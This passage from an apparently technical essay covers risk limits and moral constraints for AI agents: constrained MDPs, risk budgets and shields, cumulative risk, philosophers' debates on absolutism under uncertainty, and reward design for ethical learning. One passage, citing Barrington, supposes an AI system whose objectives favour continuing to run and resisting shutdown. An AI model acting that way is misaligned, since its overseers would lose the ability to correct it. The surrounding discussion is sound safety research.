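Suppose a fair coin determines whether the robot receives an urgent parcel (state X) or an ordinary one (state Y). A shortcut through the market earns 3 extra points in X or 1 in Y, with a 0.10 chance of injuring someone in either state. The town allows an overall chance of injury of at most 0.05, calculated before the coin toss.

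If the robot takes the shortcut with probability $x$ in X and $y$ in Y, its expected gain is $1.5x + 0.5y$ and its risk is $0.05x + 0.05y$. The limit therefore requires $x + y \le 1$. The best plan is to always take the shortcut in X and never in Y, which gives an expected gain of 1.5 at a risk of exactly 0.05.

But when the coin selects X, the remaining plan has a risk of 0.10. If the robot recalculates with the same limit of 0.05, the limit rules out its original plan. In Y, the original plan rules out the shortcut, but the same recalculation would let the robot take it half the time.

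| How the robot decides | Shortcut in X | Shortcut in Y | Expected gain | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the original plan | always | never | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| Applies a fresh limit after the toss | half the time | half the time | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Applies a fresh limit without lotteries | never | never | 0 | 0 |

The second robot exposes the town to the same overall risk as the first but gains a third less.

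Without a constraint, the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal from any state the agent reaches, according to Bellman's principle. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyses a counterexample for constrained problems by Moshe Haviv. An agent is equally likely to enter either of two regions. In the first, it has no choices and is in a bad state 20% of the time. In the second, it can choose a reward of \$10 per step, or \$20 per step with 10% of its time in bad states. The expected share of bad states may not exceed 12.5%.

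The \$20 option would bring the average to 15%, so the plan must use the \$10 option. Yet an agent that started in the second region could choose \$20, because 10% is within the limit. An agent following the plan gives up the better reward because of violations in a region it now knows it will never enter.

A rare event can have the opposite effect. Chong and colleagues imagine someone who wants to be broke at most 30% of the time in expectation. If they don't win the lottery, they can keep this share to 20%. If they win, they can squander everything and still meet the limit, because winning is so unlikely that going broke afterwards hardly changes the average. With a one in a hundred chance of winning, being broke all the time after a win would raise the average to only about 21%.

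This is much more troubling when the constraint protects other people, because a limit on average risk gives little protection to people in rare situations. Suppose there is fog on one day in fifty, and the robot never takes the shortcut on clear days. On foggy days it could then take a route that was certain to injure someone, and its overall risk would be 0.02, well within the limit of 0.05.

### Carrying the remaining budget

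One remedy is to make the remaining tolerance part of the state. The robot starts with a tolerance of 0.05 and, before the coin toss, assigns a tolerance to each result so that the average is at most 0.05. The best choice is 0.10 in X and 0 in Y. If the robot recalculates after the toss using the assigned tolerance, it still takes the shortcut in X and not in Y.

For total expected harm without discounting, let $b$ be the current budget and $c(s,a)$ the expected harm from the next action. The agent chooses an action and a budget $b_{s'}$ for every possible next state so that

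$$c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,b_{s'} \le b.$$

A state and budget together are viable if some policy's expected harm from that state is no more than the budget.

Chong and colleagues call the same idea "residual slackness". In Haviv's example, the unavoidable violations in the first region leave a limit of 5% in the second, and choosing \$10 there is optimal under that limit. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) derives a similar quantity, a "risk-to-go", for a class of risk measures that stay consistent over time, and tests it on Haviv's example.

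Shields with a risk limit also need such a memory. Könighofer and colleagues describe an agent that has four steps and a total risk limit of 0.1. At each step, it can choose a safe action or one with a 0.1 chance of disaster. A shield without memory might allow the risky action every time, because the risk from that step onward is only 0.1 if the agent acts safely afterwards. Taking the risky action at all four steps would bring the total risk to 0.34. A shield that tracks how much risk the agent has already taken allows the action only once.

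The remedy makes the problem larger, because each original state now comes with many possible budgets. It also doesn't remove Haviv's worry. In X, the robot is allowed a risk of 0.10 only because it would have been careful in Y, and Y can no longer happen. The people in the market on an X day still face twice the risk that the town meant to allow.

Haviv prefers to require that the limit hold in every possible course of events. This works for the lottery winner, who is no longer allowed to squander the money. But in Haviv's own example, it makes the constraint impossible to meet, because the agent cannot avoid the first region.

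Chong and colleagues therefore propose applying limits only to what the agent can control, with a separate limit for each region where it has a choice. The agent in the second region may then choose \$20. That seems fair to the agent, but the overall share of violations rises to 15%. If the 12.5% limit was meant to protect people from harm, those people are less protected, whether or not the agent could have prevented the harm.

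### Dilemmas of one's own making

Philosophers have long distinguished dilemmas that people bring on themselves from those that the world imposes on them. Thomas Aquinas held that a person can be trapped between two wrongs only because of an earlier wrong of their own. Alan Donagan defended a modern version of this view, arguing that a moral code can be consistent even if someone who has broken it can no longer avoid breaking it again.

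The concept of viable states makes part of this claim precise. If the agent starts in a viable state and the rules are absolute, it can always avoid a dead end, so it reaches one only after choosing an action that could take it out of the viable states. The robot creates its own dilemma in this way when it accepts the school's request. If the designer adds a rule against leaving the viable states, the robot's earlier choice also breaks a rule, as Aquinas's view requires.

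The robot with a dispatcher is different because it did nothing wrong before it had two clashing promises. Someone who shares Donagan's view would have to say that the robot's rule is stricter than its duty, which might be only to keep as many promises as it can.

Whether the agent deserves blame for a dilemma also depends on what it could have known. If the robot's map wrongly showed the school next door to the bakery, accepting the request was reasonable, even though it took the robot out of the viable states. Tracing the dilemma to an earlier mistake doesn't determine which promise the robot should keep now.

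### What an agent could do and what it would do

A state is viable if the agent could comply with the constraint from there, even if it wouldn't. Should an act be judged by what the agent could do next, or by what it would do?

The standard example is Professor Procrastinate. Holly Smith introduced the original version in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed it in 1986. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and reviews it, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate offer. If she agrees but never reviews it, the student will get no offer. The professor is able to review the paper, but if she agrees, she will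 freely choose not to review it.

Possibilists say she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action she can take. Actualists say she ought to decline, because declining would in fact turn out better.

In an MDP, possibilists and actualists assign different values to the same action. Let the moral reward be 10 for a first-rate offer, 5 for a second-rate one and 0 for none. A possibilist gives an action the value $\max_{\pi} Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, which assumes the best possible policy afterwards, so agreeing is worth 10 and declining 5. An actualist uses $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ for the policy $\pi$ that the agent will actually follow, so agreeing is worth 0.

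Possibilists can argue that the professor ought to both agree and review the paper, and that anyone who ought to do two things ought to do each of them. They also object that actualism lets her escape a duty through her own laziness. Actualists reply that if she agrees, as possibilists advise, the student will end up without a job.

Some philosophers try to keep part of both views. Travis Timmerman describes a hybrid view with a separate practical "ought", which takes an agent's failings into account. In this practical sense, an agent sometimes ought to do something wrong now to stop herself from doing something worse later. The professor therefore acts wrongly by declining, but practically ought to decline.

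Some people think that free choices require an open future, in which there may be no fact yet about what the professor would do. *Probabilism* offers them a solution. One simple version uses the probability $q$ that she will review the paper. Agreeing is then worth $10q$, so she should agree if $q$ is above one half.

When an operator decides whether to let a robot act, the robot's actual policy matters more than the best policy it could follow. A delivery robot at the first market stall may be in a viable state, because it could still turn back. But if its trained policy will take it into the crowd, the operator should keep it out of the market or fit a working shield that makes it turn back.

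## Small risks repeated over time

Even an agent that never does anything very dangerous can break a limit on harm, because small risks add up. Suppose the delivery robot has a 0.001 chance of injuring someone each time it crosses a road, and that the crossings are independent. The chance that it injures at least one person in $n$ crossings is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n.$$

This comes to 4.97% for 51 crossings, 5.07% for 52 and 63% for 1,000.

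Suppose one town rule permits any crossing with an injury risk of at most 0.001, and another limits the total chance of injury to 5%. If each crossing carries an independent risk of 0.001, the 52nd crossing satisfies the first rule but breaks the second. The robot can obey both rules by stopping after 51 crossings, but it then cannot deliver 60 parcels that each require a separate crossing.

### What the limit is counted over

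An episode is one complete run of the process, such as a working day. Suppose the robot makes 20 crossings a day, 300 days a year, for five years.

| Period | Crossings | Expected injuries | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crossing | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| One day | 20 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| One year | 6,000 | 6 | 99.8% |
| Working life | 30,000 | 30 | almost 100% |

The robot's chance of causing an injury is well below a 5% limit over one day, but far above it over a year. Meeting the limit over the robot's whole working life would require a risk of about 1.7 in a million per crossing. The average number of injuries per day doesn't reflect this growth in cumulative risk, because it stays at 0.02 however long the robot works.

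Discounting also hides the accumulated risk. If the robot has a 0.001 probability of injuring someone at each crossing and crosses roads forever, it will injure someone with probability 1. Yet with one crossing per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, its expected discounted number of injuries is only $0.001/(1-0.99) = 0.1$.

### How the limits are related

Let $V$ be the number of violations in an episode. A designer can limit it in three ways:

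- **Expected total:** $\mathbb{E}[V] \le \tau$.
- **Chance of any violation:** $P(V \ge 1) \le \delta$.
- **Zero probability:** $P(V \ge 1) = 0$.

A policy with zero probability of a violation meets any limit on the chance of a violation or on the expected number of violations, however strict. A limit on the expected number of violations, $\mathbb{E}[V]$, also limits the chance of at least one, because $P(V \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[V]$. If the robot causes at most 0.05 expected injuries a day, its chance of injuring anyone that day is at most 5%.

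A limit on the chance of any violation does not guarantee the same limit on the expected number of violations. Suppose there is a 0.001 chance that a mechanic fitted the robot's camera badly, and that a badly fitted camera makes the robot injure someone at every crossing. Over 1,000 crossings, the chance of any injury is still 0.001, but the expected number of injuries is 1. In an episode of $N$ steps with at most one violation per step, a limit of $\delta$ on the chance of any violation guarantees only that the expected total is at most $N\delta$. At a tolerance of zero, all three limits are equivalent.

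The linear program for finding compliant policies can constrain expected totals directly. To limit the chance of any violation, the designer can add a flag to the state that records whether a violation has occurred, and apply a penalty of 1 to the first violation only. The expected penalty then equals $P(V \ge 1)$.

### Why a ban on all risk is usually infeasible

A parked robot's battery might catch fire, or someone might trip over the robot in the dark. If every action, including waiting, has even a one-in-a-billion chance of injuring someone, no state is viable under a ban on all risk.

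Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, gives the example of an absolute duty to keep promises. Any action has some chance of breaking a promise you have forgotten making, so a ban on any such risk would forbid every action.

Shields that guarantee safety avoid paralysis because their models leave out remote possibilities, such as a burst pipe in the hot-water tank. Their designers therefore tolerate some risk without saying how much.

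### Permissible one at a time, impermissible together

An absolute prohibition forbids a kind of act however much good the act would do. But what should an agent do when it isn't sure whether an act is of that kind? Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, discuss a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, who may or may not be endangering them on purpose. They assume that an absolutist would forbid the shooting if the skier means no harm. (Huemer points out that many absolutists would not.)

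An absolutist could forbid the shooting if there is any chance that the skier is innocent, but the same standard would forbid almost every action. Forbidding it only when the skier is certainly innocent would make the prohibition useless, because almost nothing is certain. The obvious compromise is a threshold, such as permitting the shooting only if the chance of innocence is below 5%.

Now suppose two skiers each threaten a different group, and each has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. The agent may shoot either one, whether or not it shoots the other. But the chance that at least one is innocent is $1 - 0.96^2 = 7.8\%$, so if the threshold also applies to the two shootings together, the agent may not shoot both.

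This violates a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, then it is right to do both. The principle does not apply when a bomb-disposal expert can defuse a bomb by cutting either of two wires but would set it off by cutting both, because cutting either wire is right only if she leaves the other alone. It does apply to the robot's crossings, because each one has the same risk and benefit however many others the robot makes. With a 5% threshold, every crossing is permissible, but 52 of them together are not.

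Huemer extends the argument to every theory on which one consideration outweighs any amount of another. Derek Parfit, for example, suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Suppose a donor can support two struggling artists or give the money to the poor. Each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the threshold, so supporting either artist is a mistake, since the poor would benefit more. But the chance that at least one of them produces a masterpiece is above the threshold, so supporting both is right.

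Huemer's solution gives every moral reason a finite weight. If a violation that is certain to occur has weight $W$, one that occurs with probability $p$ has weight $pW$. Suppose an injury counts as much as 500 deliveries and each crossing has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an injury. The risk in each crossing then weighs as much as half a delivery, so the robot may cross to deliver one parcel, and it may cross 1,000 times to deliver 1,000. The verdicts are consistent because the weights for and against crossing grow together. But the total risk no longer has a limit, so this won't satisfy anyone who wanted the prohibition to cap the number of injuries.

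### Counting whole sequences, or counting per person

An absolutist could instead apply the threshold to the combined risk of everything the agent does. The 52nd crossing would then be impermissible because of the 51 before it. Huemer objects that this would rule out criminal justice. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was at most a thousandth of the threshold, they would almost certainly punish somebody innocent over millions of trials.

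It is also unclear whose acts should count. If the acts of other agents count, a thousand robots that make one crossing each reach a total risk of 63%, and most of them are forbidden to cross because of what the others have done. If only the robot's own acts count, its owner can retire it after 51 crossings and buy another, which makes nobody safer. Huemer makes a similar point about jurors, who would need different standards of proof depending on the trials they had served on before.

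These objections are strong against a fixed threshold on an ever-growing sequence, but weaker against counting accumulated risk at all. The town could limit expected injuries per thousand crossings across all robots, so an owner would gain nothing by replacing a robot. But a limit on the rate permits any number of injuries over a long enough period.

A different reply is that constraints protect individuals, so the threshold should apply to each person's total risk. If the robot meets a different pedestrian at every crossing, nobody faces a risk above 0.001 over 1,000 crossings, and every crossing is permissible. If the same crossing guard is in danger every time, her total risk passes 5% at the 52nd crossing, so the robot must stop after 51. This seems sensible, and it protects the guard in a way that a limit per crossing would not.

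But this reply can also favour much greater harm, as Huemer shows with a threshold of 10%. A soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or by destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random by a computer, each with a million innocent people in it. The shooting exceeds the threshold. The bombing does not, because each person's risk is exactly 10%, although it is certain to kill a million people. A limit on the risk to each person therefore needs to be combined with a limit on total harm.

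### What to do after some of the risk has been run

In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar suggests that deontologists, who believe in duties that do not depend only on consequences, have neglected decisions under risk because decision theory looks like consequentialism. He argues that the central tenets of decision theory should not put them off. One of his own examples, in *Ethics and Expectations*, involves a repeated choice. A villain sends a trolley towards a junction. If the agent does nothing, the trolley kills whoever is at the end of the main track. If the agent pulls a lever, the trolley goes at random to one of two other tracks. On one, it kills anyone there and stops. The other is a loop, where it kills anyone on the track and returns to the junction, and the agent has to choose again.

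In *Anton's Game*, Lazar (2016) considers an endless series of this kind. A killer called Anton threatens to kill unless the agent flips a coin, and the expected number of deaths over the whole series is one. For example, if each tails results in one death and another flip, while heads ends the game, the expected number is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = 1$. After a death, the agent faces the same prospects as before, so if flipping was right the first time, it seems right again. Some philosophers of war would instead set a limit on deaths at the start and forbid further sacrifices once it is reached. Lazar rejects this as too severe, because the agent could not flip again after tails on the first flip.

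The same problem arises for the robot after 51 crossings without an injury. The 52nd crossing is no more dangerous than the first, but a fixed risk budget forbids it, even if the parcel contains insulin. A rule that counts only future risk, however, never stops the robot, because the chance of an injury in the next 51 crossings is always 4.97%. Lazar's objection to the fixed budget is persuasive, but without that budget, something else must limit the total risk. One option is to include a risk budget in the state and reserve part of it for urgent parcels.

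In *Axiological absolutism and risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argue that absolutists can answer their critics using orthodox expected utility theory. An absolutist holds, for example, that no number of cured headaches outweighs a life. A utility function can express this if the total value of the lesser good has an upper limit.

Suppose each injury the robot causes has value −1 and $n$ deliveries are worth $0.5\,(1 - e^{-n/250})$. No number of deliveries is worth more than 0.5, so none can justify an injury that is certain to happen. The first delivery is worth about 0.002, which justifies its 0.001 risk of injury. Each later delivery adds less, and after the 173rd the next is worth less than the risk. The robot should then stop, but by that point there is a 16% chance that it has injured someone.

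This utility function respects the Two Rights principle because it makes the value of each crossing depend on how many others the robot makes. But it also gives the 174th customer's parcel less value solely because strangers have received theirs. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, shows that this kind of problem is hard to avoid. Given modest further assumptions, if some amount of one good is better than any amount of another, we cannot always compare outcomes without considering people whom the choice does not affect.

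### Absolute constraints on AI systems

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes training AI systems with absolute constraints for safety, whether or not absolutism is the right moral theory. If an AI system would otherwise kill millions of people, it is far more likely to have gone wrong than to be doing what we would want. A well-worded prohibition should therefore improve its behaviour. Similarly, a duty not to interfere with its own shutdown could make a system easier to correct, even if its objectives favour continuing to run.

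Barrington's agent avoids paralysis by rounding the expected "deontic weight" of each act, which measures how far the act would uphold or violate the agent's duties, to the nearest multiple of some unit. It then chooses the act with the best rounded weight and breaks ties by expected value. Suppose an injury weighs −1, the unit is 0.1, and a crossing has an expected weight of −0.001. The crossing's weight rounds to zero, so the robot may cross to deliver a parcel.

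Barrington prefers this to ignoring small probabilities because it accounts for how severe a violation would be. A 0.001 chance of injuring 100 people has a weight of −0.1, which does not round to zero. A rule that ignored all chances as small as 0.001 would treat that risk the same as a 0.001 chance of injuring one person.

But rounding also permits each of 1,000 crossings when the agent considers them one at a time, even though they have a weight of −1 as a single plan. Barrington discusses this problem in a footnote about someone who splits an act that is certain to kill into $n$ acts that each have a $1/n$ chance of killing. The suggested remedy is to round more finely once the agent has taken some risk. The robot would have to stop when the unit fell below 0.002, because −0.001 would no longer round to zero. This is in effect another budget, and somebody would still have to decide how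 quickly the unit should shrink.

Sensitivity to severity can also bring paralysis back. An act with a one in 100 billion chance of killing 8 billion people has an expected weight of −0.08 if each death weighs −1. This rounds to −0.1, so any act that rounds to zero takes priority over it. A unit of 10 would avoid the problem but also round almost five expected deaths to zero. Barrington says that the unit depends on context. Whoever chooses it therefore has a great deal of influence over which acts take priority.

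Tolerating small risks of an absolute wrong has another odd consequence. In one of Barrington's cases, Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, firing would kill her but prevent many other deaths. Otherwise, firing would only frighten her. Ronnie shouldn't fire if he knows the loaded chamber is next, because he would certainly kill her. He also shouldn't fire if he knows it isn't, because he would frighten her for nothing. Yet if a 0.01 risk of killing rounds to zero and firing could save enough lives, he should fire when he doesn't know. Barrington accepts this result because only uncertainty leaves Ronnie with both a reason to fire and no constraint against it.

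Barrington suggests two ways to train such a system. One is to punish risky choices even when they turn out well, such as prescribing a headache pill that cures the patient but had a 50% chance of killing them. The other is to have one module propose actions and another veto those that are too risky. Either method would need some record of past risk to stop the robot before its thousandth crossing.

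### When averages barely differ

Two policies can have nearly the same average result but very different chances of a disaster. *Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) simulates a system that runs for 20 steps, with a 2% chance at each step that conditions permanently turn bad. In normal conditions, an aggressive policy earns 1.2 points per step and a cautious one earns 1. In bad conditions, both lose 2 points per step, and the aggressive policy loses another 10 when the change happens. A run violates the constraint if its total is −40 or lower.

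Over 200,000 simulated runs of each policy, the aggressive policy averages 8.753 points and the cautious one 8.874. The aggressive policy has a 7.8% chance of violating the constraint, compared with 2.0% for the cautious one. The cautious policy falls to −40 only if conditions turn bad at the first step, whereas the aggressive one falls to −40 if they turn bad at any of the first four steps, which has a probability of $1 - 0.98^4 = 7.8\%$.

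The cautious policy still has a slightly higher average here. If the aggressive policy earned 1.21 points per normal step instead of 1.2, its average would rise by about 0.16 and exceed the cautious policy's, but its chance of a violation would not change. Duffey therefore first excludes policies whose chance of a violation, or average loss in the worst 5% of runs, is too high, and then compares the averages of the rest.

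### Training an agent on each episode

Singh and colleagues tested whether training can control violations within each episode, using the survival game Craftax. Some of their agents learned from fixed penalties, with several weights. Others learned from a penalty that training adjusted until the average number of violations met a limit. A further group maximised a utility calculated separately for each episode. For a game score $R$, $v$ violations and $k$ permitted violations, this utility was

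$$u = \sigma\big(12\,(k + 0.5 - v)\big)\,R - \rho v,$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and $\rho$ is a charge per violation. The agent keeps almost its whole score if it stays within the limit and almost none of it otherwise.

Training maximised the average of $u$ over episodes, $\mathbb{E}[u]$, so a clean episode could not make up for a bad one. At each step, the agent's reward was the change in $u$ since the previous step. These changes add up to the episode's utility, though only approximately, because training used discounting. The agent also saw its running totals, because the best action after one kill may differ from the best action before any.

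An agent needs this kind of memory to control violations per episode. Memory cannot improve expected totals in a finite discounted MDP, but two policies with the same expected total can distribute their violations very differently across episodes.

Under the rule against killing harmless creatures, Singh and colleagues compared agents with similar average scores over about 2,400 episodes each:

| Training | Average score | Episodes with any kill | Episodes with more than one | Average kills in the worst tenth |
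|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most one kill per episode | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| At most 0.5 kills on average | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed penalty, lowest weight | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The agent with a per-episode limit almost never killed twice. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the per-episode utility rather than to the running totals the agent receives, because fixed-penalty agents given the same totals did not show a matching improvement in their worst episodes. The difference was larger under the rule limiting how much wood an agent may cut, where the agent with a per-episode limit committed more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for an agent with a limit on the average. This evidence is weaker because one training run failed under that rule.

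Singh and colleagues argue that ethical limits should apply to each episode because good behaviour in one episode does not restore a creature killed in another. Good behaviour later in the same episode does not restore it either, so their argument supports counting every kill. On that measure, the agent with a per-episode limit of one did no better than the agent with a limit on the average, since it killed in more episodes (56% against 48%) and slightly more often per step. A per-episode limit of one makes most sense when a second harm on the same day is worse than the first, for instance if a small herd could recover from losing one cow but not two.

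Under a stricter version of the utility, with no tolerance for kills, the agent came much closer to protecting every creature, killing about 6.4 per million steps. Its average score fell to 30.9.

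## Turning a moral constraint into a reward

An agent that learns by trial and error usually learns from a single reward, so its designer has to put any moral constraint into that reward. Singh and colleagues tried several penalty weights and compared the resulting agents. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar, 2021) proposes calculating the weight instead. It calls this method ethical embedding and claims a formal guarantee that the agent will learn to behave ethically while pursuing its own objective. In their 2022 paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues added a preliminary step that turns moral values into rewards.

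### From norms to numbers

The agent loses one point for each norm it breaks, and the normative reward $R_N$ is the sum of these penalties. A function $E$ scores actions from −1 (very blameworthy) to 1 (very praiseworthy). The reward for praiseworthy action is $R_E(s,a) = \max(0, E(a))$, so a blameworthy action that no norm prohibits receives no penalty. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose this to avoid restricting the agent further.

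They then add the two parts with equal weight, multiply the sum by the ethical weight $w$, and add the result to the task reward $R_0$:

$$R_0 + w\,(R_N + R_E).$$

In the civility game, an agent earns −1 for hitting the other agent with the garbage, 1 for putting it in the bin, and 0 for throwing it aside where nobody is standing.

### Why a finite weight is enough

Both of the paper's theorems assume that an ethical policy exists, meaning one that breaks no norm and earns the highest attainable praise. A policy's total moral value is $V_M = V_N + V_E$.

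**Theorem 1.** If an ethical policy exists, every policy that maximises $V_M$ is ethical.

The proof uses the same fact as the test for whether an ethical policy exists, which is that $V_M$ can equal $\max V_E$ only if $V_N = 0$ and $V_E$ is at its maximum. An ethical policy achieves $V_M = \max V_E$, so every policy that maximises $V_M$ must achieve it too.

**Theorem 2.** If a finite MDP has an ethical policy, the algorithm returns a reward under which every optimal policy is ethical-optimal, meaning it does best on the task among the ethical policies.

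For this to be true, some finite weight must be large enough. Let $V_0^*$ and $V_M^*$ be the task value and moral value of an ethical-optimal policy, and let $\pi$ be any deterministic policy that is not ethical. By Theorem 1, $V_M^{\pi} < V_M^*$. The ethical-optimal policy has the higher weighted total exactly when

$$w > \frac{V_0^{\pi} - V_0^*}{V_M^* - V_M^{\pi}}.$$

The denominator is positive, so the right side is a finite number. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so one of these numbers is the largest. With any positive weight above that maximum, the ethical-optimal policy beats every unethical deterministic policy. It also beats every ethical policy that does worse on the task, because all ethical policies have the same $V_M$.

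Randomised policies don't change the result. The value of a randomised policy is an average of the values of deterministic policies, so it can equal the highest total only if each of those values does.

The theorem concerns optimal policies, so it doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow the norms while it is still learning. An agent that learns from penalties has to break a norm to find out the penalty for breaking it.

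### The algorithm on the civility game

To find the smallest sufficient weight, the designer proceeds in three steps:

1. Compute the convex hull, which here means the policies that are best for at least one positive weight.
2. Pick out the two value pairs on the hull with the highest moral value.
3. Find the weight at which their totals are equal, and use any weight above it.

The civility game has three policies on its convex hull:

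| Policy | Task value $V_0$ | Moral value $V_M$ | Best for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −0.5 | below 5.2 |
| Regimented | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The ethical policy overtakes the regimented one, which keeps the norm but earns only half the praise, when

$$0.59 + 0.24w > 1.43 + 0.12w,$$

which gives $w > 0.84/0.12 = 7$.

The algorithm can ignore the unethical policy in the last step because each additional unit of moral value along the hull requires giving up more task value. Moving from the unethical policy to the regimented one gives up 3.24 points of task value for 0.62 of moral value, or about 5.2 per unit. Moving from the regimented policy to the ethical one gives up 7 per unit. Comparing the ethical policy directly with the unethical one would give a weight of only 5.5, at which the agent would learn the regimented policy.

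The figure of 7 depends heavily on the game's discount factor. The published values match an agent for which using the bin delays arrival by one step. Arriving now earns 20 points, while arriving one step later earns −1 now and $0.7 \times 20 = 14$ afterwards, a total of 13. The delay therefore lowers the total by 7 points, and a weight of 7 offsets this because the praise for using the bin is worth one point before weighting. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same delay would lower the total by only 3 points. The weight matches the reduction from one step's delay in this game, and it would be a mistake to read it as a measure of how much civility matters.

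Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose a weight of 7.1 and trained an agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. After fewer than 1,500 episodes, the agent's value estimates settled at those of the ethical policy. *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (Rodríguez Soto, 2023) applied the method to a conversational agent that surveys simulated players of a game. The agent learned to ask its questions respectfully while still collecting information.

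### When no ethical policy exists

Suppose a robot delivers food parcels to people in need and earns one point of praise per parcel. A norm forbids it from driving across a school playground. Policy A avoids the playground and delivers one parcel before the robot has to return. Policy B crosses the playground once and delivers three.

| Policy | $V_N$ | $V_E$ | $V_M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
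| B | −1 | 3 | 2 |

If these are the only policies, neither is ethical, because earning the highest praise requires breaking the norm. The summed moral reward is higher for B, so the method trains the robot to cross the playground. If a designer sees the violation and raises the weight, B's advantage only grows.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues require a moral value to be consistent, meaning that a prohibited action must have a negative score. But this rule applies to each action separately. Crossing the playground is penalized and delivering a parcel is praised, so the rule is satisfied even though crossing the playground lets the agent deliver more parcels.

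Multiplying the norm penalties by some factor $k$ would help in this case. Policy B would then score $3 - k$, so A would score higher for any $k$ above 2. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023) prove in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* that rescaling the penalties or the praise does not change which behaviour the method promotes, but their theorem assumes that the same policy can minimise violations and maximise praise. The parcel robot has no such policy, and changing $k$ from 1 to 3 changes the trained policy from B to A. A designer therefore has to check that such a policy exists before ignoring the scales.

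### Narrow margins

Even when the condition holds, the smallest sufficient weight leaves little room for error. At a weight of 7.1, the ethical policy in the civility game has a total of 2.294 and the regimented policy has 2.282, a difference of 0.012, or about half a percent. Q-learning found the ethical policy in this tiny game, but a slightly inaccurate learner could easily choose the regimented one.

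The proof of Theorem 2 can be extended to show how much accuracy the learner needs. Let $w_0$ be the smallest weight at which the ethical-optimal policy is at least tied for best, and suppose the learner's policy $\pi$ falls short of the best total by $\varepsilon$ at a larger weight $w$. At $w_0$, no policy beats the ethical-optimal one, so

$$V_0^{\pi} - V_0^* \le w_0\,(V_M^* - V_M^{\pi}).$$

At $w$, the shortfall in the total is

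$$\varepsilon = w\,(V_M^* - V_M^{\pi}) - (V_0^{\pi} - V_0^*).$$

Together these give

$$V_M^* - V_M^{\pi} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{w - w_0}.$$

With a weight of $w = 7.1$ and an inaccuracy of $\varepsilon = 0.012$, the agent can lose up to 0.12 of moral value, the same amount the regimented policy loses. Raising the weight to 17 with the same inaccuracy reduces the maximum loss to 0.0012.

Theorem 2 sets no upper limit on the weight, so in theory the designer should choose one far above the minimum, but large weights can disrupt learning. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, prefer the smallest weight that works, partly because very large rewards can make a neural network's updates explode and can lead agents to ignore their own goals.

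In one experiment, agents learned to gather apples and donate some to others. When trained with a very large weight on the moral reward, one agent had a task return of −250 and a moral return of 20.1. With a weight of 1.6, its returns were −180 and 20.7. If the other agents behaved the same way in both cases, raising the weight could not lower an exact optimiser's moral return. The loss would have to come from the learning algorithm or from the other agents, who were also learning.

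### Rare harms and rising stakes

For the delivery robot, Short is worth 3 points more than Long but carries a 0.10 chance of injuring someone. If each injury subtracts one point of moral value and the town bans all risk, the weight on moral value must exceed $3/0.10 = 30$ for the robot to choose Long. For an injury risk of $q$, the weight must exceed $3/q$. A risk of 0.001 requires a weight above 3,000, and a risk of one in a million requires a weight above 3 million.

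Weights of this size are hard to learn from. If each trip through the market carries a one-in-a-million risk of injury, Short would look 3 points better than Long until the first injury, which would take a million trips on average. Even after a million trips, one injury more or less than expected would change the average reward by 3 points, which equals the difference in task value between the two routes.

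The right weight also changes with the environment. Suppose the designer chooses a weight of 40 for a risk of 0.10. If the market later becomes quieter and the risk falls to 0.05, Short scores $8 - 40 \times 0.05 = 6$ and beats Long's 5, so an agent retrained with the old weight would choose Short. That choice may seem sensible to someone willing to trade safety for speed, but it violates a ban on all risk.

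A higher task reward has a similar effect. If a customer offers 2 extra points for a quick delivery and the risk is still 0.10, Short scores $10 - 4 = 6$ at a weight of 40, and the robot goes through the crowd.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, prove a general result of this kind. Their agent chooses between an action that completes its task and one that follows a rule of conduct. Let $u_T$ be how much the task action is worth to the task and $u_C$ how much the other action is worth to good conduct. An agent with fixed weights $\theta_T$ and $\theta_C$ chooses the task action with probability

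$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_T u_T - \theta_C u_C)}}.$$

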